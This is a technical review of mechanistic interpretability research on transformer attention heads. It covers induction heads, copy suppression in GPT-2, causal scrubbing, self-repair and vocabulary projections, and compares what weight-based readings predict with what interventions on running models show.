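Substituting this on both sides of the second-layer score gives four terms. One compares the two tokens directly, one involves only Q-composition, one involves both kinds, and the K-composition term is

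Σ_m A_jm t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E) t_m

If h1 puts all its attention on the previous token, only the m = j − 1 term remains. The matrix in brackets then has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible token just before the source position. An induction head should have high scores on the diagonal, where these two tokens are the same.

The explanation predicts that the K-composition matrix should match tokens with themselves and that the full OV circuit W_U W_OV^h2 W_E should copy them. The team tested both predictions with the eigenvalue score. The 64 × 64 shortcut for the K-composition matrix is W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1 W_E W_E^T (W_Q^h2)^T. When the team plotted the heads by their two scores, all the induction heads were in the corner where both scores are strongly positive.

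This check adds information beyond the large K-composition that first led the team to notice these heads, because the composition score measures only size. If we flipped the sign of the previous-token head's W_V, the score would stay the same, but every eigenvalue of the K-composition matrix would change sign, and the induction head would avoid exactly the positions it should attend to. A large score also doesn't require the OV circuit to copy.

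Adding a constant to a row can inflate the matching score, so a high score is better evidence when the head also behaves as predicted on text.

### An error in the composition diagram

After publication, the team found a bug in the code behind their diagram of composition scores. To save computation, their library had applied the eigenvalue shortcut, which swaps PR for RP, to the Frobenius norm, which depends on singular values. For K-composition, the numerator should have been

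‖(W_Q^h2)^T W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1‖

but the code moved a factor from one end of the product to the other and computed, for example,

‖W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1 (W_Q^h2)^T‖

For heads of dimension one, with all four vectors scaled to length 1, the correct numerator is |k · o|, while the faulty one is |k · o| |v · q|. The extra factor measures how closely the direction the earlier head reads aligns with the direction the later head's query reads.

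An induction head needs v and q to align, because the previous-token head reads a token's identity along v, and the later head compares it with the current token's identity, which its query reads along q. Suppose two pairs of heads both have |k · o| = 0.8, but |v · q| is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. The correct score is 0.8 for both. The faulty score is 0.72 for the pair that could perform induction and 0.08 for the other, so the bug made induction stand out and hid other kinds of composition.

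The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but the original claim that K-composition involved only one first-layer head was wrong. The diagram also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Such a head could help an induction head match more than one preceding token, and the team had already described more complex circuits of this kind in other models.

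The bug also meant that the team selected its heads with a score that already favoured matching, so the eigenvalue check is somewhat less independent than it first appeared. The check isn't circular, because the faulty score doesn't depend on signs either.

### Tests on the running model

Elhage and colleagues also tested the induction heads on text without ordinary statistical patterns, a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. A head that copied tokens based on how plausible they were as successors would have failed, since no random token is a more plausible successor than another. Other researchers later tested the explanation more strictly with causal scrubbing.

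The weights had shown no significant V-composition in this model, but 144 individually weak virtual heads might still matter together. They exist only in the expanded equations, so there is no single activation to remove. The team instead ran the model several times and controlled how many heads a signal could pass through:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Compute and save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
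3. Run it with the patterns fixed and add the outputs saved in step 2. Each of these was computed from token embeddings alone, so the logits now include every path through one head. Save the new head outputs as well.
4. Run it once more and add the outputs saved in step 3. Paths through two heads now count too, which completes a two-layer model.

The drop in loss (the model's prediction error) from step 2 to step 3 measures the contribution of individual heads, and the further drop in step 4, which was small, measures that of virtual heads. Most of the individual heads' contribution came from the second layer, where the induction heads are.

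The experiment keeps the attention patterns fixed at their normal values, so they still include the first-layer heads' effects through Q- and K-composition. It therefore supports ignoring V-composition in this model but does not test whether Q- or K-composition can be ignored. The experiment did not depend on the faulty norm calculation.

### Larger models

In the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour instead of their weights. They wanted to study models with many layers and MLPs, where they found it much harder to work out the circuit from the matrices. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. A head can meet this definition without K-composition from a previous-token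 head.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) examined whether induction heads explain in-context learning, defined as a model predicting tokens better later in a text than near its start. The researchers measured this as the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. Most of the ability appeared in a short period early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. Changing the architecture in a way that shifted the timing of one also shifted the other.

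Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and mainly correlational for large models. They also proposed that induction heads in large models match similar tokens, such as a word and its translation, as well as identical ones, but they had no general proof of this from the mechanism.

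More recent ablations give causal evidence in somewhat larger models, though on a narrower task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) had models learn patterns in synthetic token sequences from the context alone. When the outputs of all induction heads were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. The sequences were artificial, so the result does not settle how much induction heads contribute on ordinary text.

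### Composition scores during training

Composition scores need only the weights, so researchers can compute them at any point in training, even before a head has a recognisable function. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this for a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using an estimate of how many ways the weights can vary without affecting the loss.

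The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common sequences of three or four tokens. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads between about steps 6,500 and 17,000, and two second-layer heads became induction heads starting at about step 8,500. The K-composition scores between these first-layer and second-layer heads began to rise earlier, between steps 900 and 6,500. Later in training, the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fell.

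Hoogland and colleagues concluded that the foundations of the induction circuit form before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The claim about attention patterns seems slightly too strong, because they also report a small rise in previous-token attention among some first-layer heads in the same early stage. They also picked out the relevant pairs of heads knowing how training ended, so their result doesn't show whether someone watching only the early scores could have predicted which heads would form the circuit.

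In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of model and found that one of the two induction heads mattered more for code. Ablating it most harmed predictions on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Both heads use the same basic induction mechanism, so identifying that mechanism does not explain this difference.

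### Induction circuits as directions in weight space

A composition score reduces all the weights that connect two heads to one number. Recent work on small models instead splits a head's QK matrix into parts with separate functions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a modified two-layer transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

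Much the same team (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extended the result in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* to a wider class of tasks, in which the model has to work out the next token from short blocks of tokens, such as pairs. They proved that if a model's weights start as a combination of certain basic matrices, training keeps them that way on average. The proof assumes that token embeddings are perpendicular and that each head has a fixed OV matrix that writes into its own subspace.

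Each basic matrix corresponds to one simple operation, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token against one that an earlier head has copied. A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 of them. When the team trained such a model to complete pairs of tokens, four grew substantially:

| Direction | Location | Form | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | First-layer QK matrix | M | Attends to the previous position |
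| β | Second-layer QK matrix | I (W_OV^h1)^+ | Matches the current token with the token that h1 copied |
| γ | Output weights | I (W_OV^h2)^+ | Predicts the token that h2 copied |
| δ | Output weights | C | Predicts the current token's memorised partner |

Here M shifts positions back by one, I keeps the token part of a vector and removes the position part, and C maps each token to its usual partner. The superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a head's OV matrix.

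The directions α, β and γ form an induction head, and in ablations these three alone were enough for the model to learn from context. They also fit the 2021 weight check. If we put β into the K-composition matrix, (W_OV^h1)^+ cancels W_OV^h1 and leaves W_E^T W_E. For perpendicular embeddings of equal length, this is a multiple of the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is positive and the matching score is exactly 1.

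The fourth direction helps explain why induction heads form late. The model learns δ first because memorising common pairs takes only one change to the weights. Those pairs then produce almost no error, and so almost no training signal for induction. Musat and colleagues proved that the signal for α, β and γ shrinks roughly to the share of examples that the model cannot answer from memorised pairs. If 10% of queries use rare tokens, and 10% of the rest have an unusual partner, that share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the relevant pair in the context strengthens the signal.

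The team also used the basic matrices to find circuits in trained models. The task was two-hop induction, in which a model sees pairs such as "B C" and "A B" and has to answer "A" with "C". They trained two five-layer models with one head per layer, and wrote each model's weights as a combination of 1,428 basic directions. They then removed directions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, and stopped when any further removal would have raised the error above a set limit.

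| Weights kept | Accuracy, model 1 | Accuracy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 basic directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Directions left after elimination | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| Four essential directions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

In both models, a token passed through the OV matrices of two heads in turn before reaching the output weights. These circuits therefore rely on V-composition, which the 2021 language model barely used. V-composition is clearly useful for a two-hop task.

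The four essential directions are the ones you would expect from the standard account of induction. The others, which Musat and colleagues call aiding directions, reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. They describe the benefit of these directions as marginal in the main text but as much more than a slight refinement in the appendix, and the accuracies support the latter description. In the second model, the only aiding direction is a small negative multiple of I in the second-layer head's QK matrix. It lowers attention to other copies of the current token while the same head matches that token against preceding ones. Ablating the whole head would remove both effects at once.

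## 2022 to 2024: Testing weight readings against interventions

Most of the weight readings so far came from models with one or two attention layers. GPT-2 small has twelve, with an MLP after each, so it is harder to know what a head's input contains. From 2022, researchers compared weight readings of individual heads with interventions on running models. In language models, the two methods agreed well on what heads write and less well on where they attend.

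### Name mover heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched for the heads that GPT-2 small uses on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the answer is the name that has appeared only once. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56.

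The team developed path patching to find the responsible heads. For each sentence, they wrote a second one from the same template with three unrelated names. They then ran the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output on the second sentence and holding every other head's output at its original value. The replacement could therefore affect the logits directly or through MLPs, but not through another head.

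Patching had a large effect for only a few heads near the end of the model. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 (L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero) greatly reduced the correct name's lead. These heads gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average, and the team called them name mover heads. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 increased the lead, so the team called them negative name mover heads.

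Patching showed that these heads matter on these sentences, but not that they copy names in general, so the team ran a top-k copy test on the heads' OV matrices. They took the residual vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which gives the output the head would produce if it attended only to that name. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was in the top five. For the negative heads, they first flipped the sign of the OV matrix, so a pass meant that the head strongly suppressed the name.

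| Heads | Names that passed | Average head |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | over 95% for each head | under 20% |
| Negative name movers, sign flipped | 98% | 12% |

The test doesn't use the heads' attention patterns, and its results agree with those from patching. In actual IOI sentences, the more attention a name mover gave to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81), as expected from an OV matrix that copies.

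However, the test covered only names, and patching had already selected the heads. Wang and colleagues also identified heads that detect repeated names, including two induction heads. For lack of time, they neither tested whether the QK matrices of the duplicate-detecting heads match identical tokens nor repeated the 2021 eigenvalue analysis on the induction heads. Researchers later tried to recover the connections between the circuit's heads from the weights.

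### Why raw embeddings fail in GPT-2

The copy test started from the residual stream after the first MLP layer rather than from the embedding matrix W_E. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (W_U = W_E^T), so the direct path W_U W_E equals W_E^T W_E, which is symmetric. Alone, this path would give "Obama" after "Barack" the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama". Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the embeddings, so it would also tend to predict that each token repeats.

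The first MLP layer appears to re-encode tokens in a form that later layers can use. *Copy Suppression* tested this by deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer added its output. The model's loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers seem to depend little on the raw embedding.

The team therefore replaced W_E with effective embeddings. A token's effective embedding is the first MLP layer's output for that token with attention switched off, so it depends on no other token. We can write the matrix of these vectors as MLP0(W_E), and the full OV circuit becomes

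W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

Computing it requires running one layer on every token in the vocabulary, but no text. Migliarini used vectors from after the first MLP layer for the same reason when studying the head that avoids its own token. The vectors in the IOI copy test differed slightly because they also contained what the first attention layer had added from the sentence.

### Copy suppression

Negative name movers are puzzling because they lower the logit of the correct answer. According to *Copy Suppression*, the behavior that makes L10H7 harmful on the IOI task is useful on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI sentence, the token that earlier heads copy is the correct name, so suppressing it makes the prediction worse.

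Under this account, each diagonal entry of the OV circuit should be among the most negative in its column, because attending to a token should lower that token's own logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was one of the ten most negative, compared with about 0.02% by chance. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

The team then examined pairs of positions in web text where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to the source. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten that the head suppressed most, so the OV reading held nearly as well on real text. In 42% of pairs, the source was in the top ten but the head suppressed another token more, usually a related form, such as "prison" when the source was "prisons".

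On the QK side, the head's query has to respond to what the model is about to predict, not to the current token. Components that predict a token write along its unembedding vector, so the team used those vectors as queries:

W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of rows. An ordinary head that attends to repetitions of the current token might also produce this pattern, because GPT-2's unembedding vectors are the same as its raw embeddings. As a control, the team also used effective embeddings for the queries, and the diagonal stood out much less. This suggests that L10H7 matches predictions, not just repeated tokens.

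Another check applied the QK test to every head in the larger GPT-2 medium. The two heads whose weights stood out most were among the three that most reduced the correct name's lead on the IOI task, so their behaviour confirmed the selection made from the weights.

### How much of L10H7 the reading explains

To test the account on the running model, the team removed everything from L10H7's output except copy suppression. They kept only the part of each source token's contribution that lay along that token's own unembedding vector and lowered its logit. They also kept contributions from only the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.

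They measured the result with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_removed

D_restricted is the average divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the restricted head. D_removed is the same measure with the head's whole direct effect on the logits replaced by an average. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only the head's output preserved 81.1%, and restricting only the source tokens preserved 95.2%.

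Other measures and stricter tests gave quite different results:

| Test of L10H7 | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Restricted head, KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Restricted head, average change in loss | 82% |
| Restricted head, average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed using only the source token's unembedding direction, KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections for each token | 61% |

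The gap between 82% and 45% arises partly because L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. These opposite changes cancel in an average of signed changes but not in an average of absolute changes.

The headline figure is also weaker evidence about the weights than it seems, because the main ablation chose source tokens from the running model's predictions, not from W_QK. Only the last two rows of the table test whether the head's queries work as the QK reading assumes, and the simplest version of that reading explained just a quarter of the effect. The team found that part of the query perpendicular to the unembedding direction also matters, but they don't know what it represents.

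The keys computed from effective embeddings were imperfect too. At positions where L10H7 was especially useful, it gave its main source tokens an average of 0.21 of its attention. Using effective embeddings for those tokens' keys reduced that attention by a median of 0.09.

The restrictions that preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect also preserved over 50% of the effect for many other late heads, though none scored as high. I would therefore treat the OV reading as well supported and the QK reading as a useful but incomplete approximation.

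### The same head in 2025

Earlier researchers had found that amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 helped GPT-2 recover a fact after reading a false statement, and suggested that the heads suppress false information. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this against the simpler idea that the heads suppress copying in general.

The researchers used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 answered 412 of 10,000 prompts correctly. When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by ten, it answered 5,274 correctly. When they replaced the false statements with true ones, the same amplification made the model fail to repeat the correct answer in more than 30% of cases, so the heads also suppress true statements.

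This result is expected from the OV circuit, because its entries don't depend on whether the statement around a token is true. The weight reading was correct in this case, while the other hypothesis was based on interventions that used only prompts with false statements.

In 62.3% of the prompts, the correct answer appeared inside the subject's name. With tenfold amplification, GPT-2 answered 71% of these correctly but only 23% of the others, so much of the apparent recall may have been copying from the prompt. The amplified attention weights can also exceed 1, which never happens in normal use. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the heads' effect than for its size.

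### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

The 2021 eigenvalue scores suggested that induction heads match and copy, but they didn't measure how much of a head's effect matching and copying explain. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a stricter test. Researchers state which parts of a computation matter, then replace everything else with values from a different input chosen at random. If the explanation is complete, the model should perform about as well as before.

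*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer. The researchers used attention patterns to choose two induction heads and a previous-token head. They tested predictions after tokens where induction usually helps. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. The researchers treated this 0.053 difference as the full effect and measured how much of it each explanation recovered.

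In the simple explanation, an induction head's queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and its keys depend only on the preceding token through the previous-token head. The researchers tested each part separately and then all three together, and they added more detail in later versions of the explanation.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
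| Simple | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effects of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also using the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treating three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple explanation works well for values, which determine what the induction heads copy, but poorly for queries. Three first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token and other copies of it. Their output is almost the same as if they attended only to the current token, so in effect they re-encode it. The induction heads' queries depend on this new encoding.

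GPT-2's first MLP layer causes a similar problem, although the model discussed here has no MLPs. In both models, a QK reading that starts from raw embeddings uses the wrong input. The 2021 K-composition matrix also used raw embeddings on the query side, so a high matching score could be correct and still leave out much of what determines attention.

The 35% result didn't surprise the researchers. Some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction-head paper had also guessed roughly the right figure beforehand. The simple account was a useful outline, but nobody involved seems to have considered it complete.

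### Replacing a QK matrix with the identity

Small models allow more drastic tests. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer on sequences of vectors in which each vector is c times the previous one plus a fixed vector d. The model had to predict the next vector without being given c or d.

In the last layer, the QK circuits looked like the identity matrix and the OV circuits like its negative. Such a head would attend to earlier vectors that resemble the current one and subtract them. The eigenvalue copying scores were also negative.

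Bhargav and Gu tested the QK reading by replacing the matrices of five last-layer heads. A 64-dimensional head cannot have the 128 × 128 identity as its QK matrix, so they used a low-rank approximation. They chose a random query matrix and used its pseudo-inverse for the keys. The product projects vectors onto a random 64-dimensional subspace, so the attention score is the dot product of the two projected vectors. The model's mean squared error stayed at 0.0001.

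They saw this as strong evidence that the original QK matrices act like the identity. The result is consistent with that reading, but they reported no control, such as replacing the same matrices with unrelated random ones. Replacing all the middle layer's head outputs with averages raised the error only to 0.0002, so at this precision an unchanged error could also mean that the exact attention pattern of these heads matters little.

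The first layer shows the opposite problem, since it was closer to copying the vectors it normally receives than its matrix suggests. Its combined OV circuit didn't look like the identity, but its output on actual residual vectors was roughly proportional to the input, with an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for random vectors.

Bhargav and Gu attributed the difference to the heads writing mostly outside the embedding space, where they measured about 84% of the output's length. But a random direction in a 128-dimensional space would also have about 83% of its length outside a 40-dimensional subspace, so their measurement gives little support to this explanation.

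### From a weight reading to a proof

Interventions can test only the inputs that researchers choose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used weight readings to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 models, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

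The algorithm is easy to see in the weights. The QK circuit gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of the destination token. Each increase of 1 in the number adds about 1.24 to the score, and since e^1.24 is about 3.4, the head gives "41" about 3.4 times as much attention as "40". The OV circuit then copies the number. Copying fails only for roughly the seven smallest numbers, which matters only if all four numbers are that small, as in about one sequence in 7,000.

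Running the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million, would prove its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues instead used the model's structure to prove that its average accuracy is at least 95.3%, with about four million times less computation. They considered only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and made worst-case assumptions about how the rest of a sequence could affect the answer.

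Using more of the weight reading made the proofs shorter but weakened their guarantees. Some proofs replaced a matrix with its main singular direction and a bound on the remainder. One class of shorter proof guaranteed only about 70%, and some of the crudest guaranteed almost nothing.

The parts left out of the reading have no simple structure. When Gross and colleagues removed the position-dependent part of the QK circuit, average accuracy barely changed. But a proof must cover the worst case, in which small leftovers in different matrices combine in the most harmful way. They call these compounding structureless errors and see them as a key obstacle to compact proofs.

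### Why weight readings and patching can disagree

An OV entry gives a head's effect under full attention, while patching measures its combined effect from all sources on particular prompts. If the entry for copying a token is 5 but the head's attention to that token is only 0.01, the contribution is 0.05, so the head barely copies the token on that prompt even though its weights allow it to.

The OV matrix also doesn't show how the rest of the model uses a head's output. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads in the IOI circuit help mainly by signalling the position of the repeated name, rather than by predicting the next token as they usually do. Knowing that such a head copies tokens would not have revealed this role.

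Heads with similar weights can also serve different purposes depending on their position in the model. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which one head copies numbers and another suppresses copying. Their QK circuits are similar, as in GPT-2's copying and suppressing heads. But here the heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot detect and correct the copying head's errors, as L10H7 might. Instead, it makes small adjustments to the copying head's predictions.

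Ablation has a different problem, which is that other heads may compensate for the ones removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had little effect before the ablation but contributed much of the lead after it. Path patching shows that the name movers contribute most of the answer in a normal run, although the ablation alone would suggest that they hardly matter.

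The team suspected that this was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could train a model to keep spare components. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout. It also found that a layer's direct effect on the output predicted the effect of removing that layer much less accurately than one would expect.

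Such self-repair is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B on one million tokens. If a head adds 2 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed such repair, though removing them usually still lowered the logit slightly.

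Weight readings can help explain why repair happens. *Copy Suppression* combined the name movers' OV matrices with the QK matrices of later heads. When a name mover copies a name, backup heads attend less to that name and negative heads attend more to it. Removing the name movers should therefore make the backup heads copy the correct name more and the negative heads suppress it less.

Both changes occurred, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair. But removing the correct name's unembedding direction from the input of most backup heads changed their effect very little. These heads must respond to something else in the name movers' output, so the weight reading is only a partial explanation.

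Finally, patching results depend on the prompts and the replacement values. For ablations, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still have contained that information. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output.

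An average over prompts can also hide a strong effect. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 had almost no average effect on the choice between true and false answers. But the head favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language.

Whether a head's suppression helps or hurts performance can also depend on the task and on which name the head attends to. In GPT-2, L10H7 suppresses the correct name on IOI sentences, which hurts performance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a similar name task in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it replaced the outputs of individual heads with averages and found one head that helps by suppressing the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

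### Which evidence should win

The case for trusting interventions over weights is that every weight reading depends on an assumption about the head's input. The failures in GPT-2 and in the scrubbed induction heads mostly came from wrong assumptions about queries and keys, and such errors are hard to detect from the matrices alone. An intervention on the running model uses the actual inputs, including any information that researchers didn't know was there. Redwood Research holds that all interpretability work must establish how well an interpretation explains a behaviour, and a large diagonal in a QK circuit is not enough to establish that.

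Defenders of weight evidence can point out that interventions have produced labels that fit only some prompts. "Negative name mover" described L10H7's effect on one task, and the head's supposed role in suppressing falsehoods didn't hold when the prompts changed. *Copy Suppression* warns that explanations based on narrow sets of prompts can mislead researchers when they don't generalize. Ablating an important head can also make it look dispensable because other heads take over its function.

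I think researchers should rely on interventions to determine what a head does on a given kind of text, because that depends on where the head attends. Interventions cannot establish what it would do on every possible input, which requires analyzing the weights, ideally with a proof like those for the maximum-finding models. In language models, OV readings deserve more confidence than QK readings because they have held up better when tested.

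| Head | Weight prediction | Intervention or other test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers in GPT-2 small | Copy names (over 95% pass, against under 20% for an average head) | Patching each reduces the correct name's lead, but removing all three costs only 5% | Confirmed; ablation hides their importance |
| Negative name movers in GPT-2 small | Suppress names (98%, against 12%) | Patching them increases the lead | Confirmed on this task |
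| L10H7 on general text | Attends to predicted tokens and suppresses them | Restricted head keeps 76.9% of the effect; the simplest query test keeps 25% | OV reading well supported; QK reading incomplete |
| Backup name movers in GPT-2 small | Attend less to names that name movers copy | Take over when name movers are removed | Direction correct; mechanism only partly explained |
| Induction heads in a two-layer model | Match the current token and copy its successor | Simple explanation recovers 35% of the effect; a refined one recovers 86% | Copying well supported; matching oversimplified |
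| Last-layer heads in the recurrence model | Attend to similar vectors and subtract them | Error unchanged after QK replacement in five heads | Consistent, but no control |
| Heads in the maximum-finding models | Attend to the largest number and copy it | Proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy; actual accuracy is 99.92% | Confirmed over all inputs, with a looser bound |

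## 2022 to 2025: Naming what a head does from vocabulary projections

A head that maps "France" to "Paris" would fail every copy test, even though its OV circuit contains the mapping. In 2022, researchers began looking for such functions in the weights. Some looked for themes in lists of top tokens, while others chose a function in advance and scored every head on it.

### Weights as tables of token pairs

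The full OV circuit W_U W_OV W_E strictly describes a head whose input is a raw token embedding, which is rarely the case beyond the first layer. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, gave a justification that covers later layers too. They describe any residual vector x by its vocabulary scores, s = W_U x. If a matrix L undoes W_U, so that L W_U = I, then x = L s, and a head that attends fully to x writes a vector with the scores

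W_U W_OV x = (W_U W_OV L) s

The matrix in brackets maps one set of vocabulary scores to another. The same substitution turns the attention score x_i^T W_QK x_j into s_i^T (L^T W_QK L) s_j.

The pseudo-inverse of W_U, the obvious choice for L, works badly because its top few scores don't represent the whole vector, and nobody can read all 50,000. Dar and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium the top scores represent the vector better with the transpose W_U^T, although it isn't an exact inverse. In GPT-2, W_U^T is the same matrix as W_E, so the result is the full OV circuit again. On this view, its columns apply to any input that resembles a mixture of tokens.

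They looked through the top 50 token pairs for some of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads and found heads for word parts, gender, geography, spelling and various topics. They chose these heads by hand, so we can't estimate from these examples what share of heads is readable.

They also split each OV matrix into 64 terms, pairing each row of W_V with the matching column of W_O, and read both vectors as token lists. These terms, unlike the full product, depend on the arbitrary way training splits W_OV into its two factors.

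### Singular vectors as token lists

Singular value decomposition removes most of this arbitrariness because it starts from the product W_OV. In *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) projected the singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices into the vocabulary and used a language model to interpret the resulting lists of tokens. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), they found that the singular vectors often give interpretable directions.

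Each term σ u v^T of an OV matrix gives two lists. The products of v with the token embeddings show which tokens the channel reads, and W_U u shows which tokens it promotes. The channel's contribution to the full OV circuit is σ times the input token's score times the output token's score. Suppose σ is 2 and the scores are those in brackets:

| Input token | Output "summer" (0.7) | Output "winter" (−0.6) |
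|---|---|---|
| "hot" (0.9) | 1.26 | −1.08 |
| "cold" (−0.8) | −1.12 | 0.96 |

Replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves the table unchanged because the minus signs cancel. The sign the software returns is arbitrary, so a list of only the highest-scoring tokens shows half of the channel. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore treats each singular vector and its negative as separate features. The signs of u and v must flip together, because pairing the top inputs with the bottom outputs would wrongly suggest that "hot" promotes "winter".

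Whether a head reads along the left or the right singular vectors also depends on notation. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which analyzes the heads of the image-text model CLIP in this way, uses row vectors, so a head reads along the left singular vectors and writes along the right ones. Campregher and colleagues write the matrix as W_O W_V and unembed the right singular vectors. These are the directions the head reads under that formula, but they would be the directions it writes in code that stores the product as W_V W_O.

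A more serious limit is that one channel ranks the outputs identically for every input with a positive score. If "France" promotes "Paris" above "Tokyo", then so does "Japan". So a list of countries and a list of capitals don't show that a head maps each country to its own capital. Elhelo and Geva (2024) similarly object in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* that Millidge and Black's approach leaves out the mappings from inputs to outputs.

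The individual channels may not be well defined either. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors gives an equally valid decomposition, and when they are close, a small change in the weights can mix the two lists. Brown, who had decomposed an image classifier with colleagues, agreed with Millidge and Black that the top direction, the one with the largest singular value, is systematically less interpretable. In the image model, it tended to respond to a fur or hair texture that many classes share.

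Reading a head's singular vectors has some theoretical support. In the toy models of *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), the singular vectors of the QK matrix came to align with features during training, but only under certain conditions and for at most as many features as the head has dimensions.

### Successor heads

Researchers can avoid guessing what a list of tokens represents by choosing a function first, then looking for heads that perform it. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". Their dataset has eight kinds of sequence: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters.

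The test for successor heads uses each token's column in the OV circuit computed from effective embeddings. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" has a higher logit in that column than any other day. The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head passes, and a successor head scores above one half.

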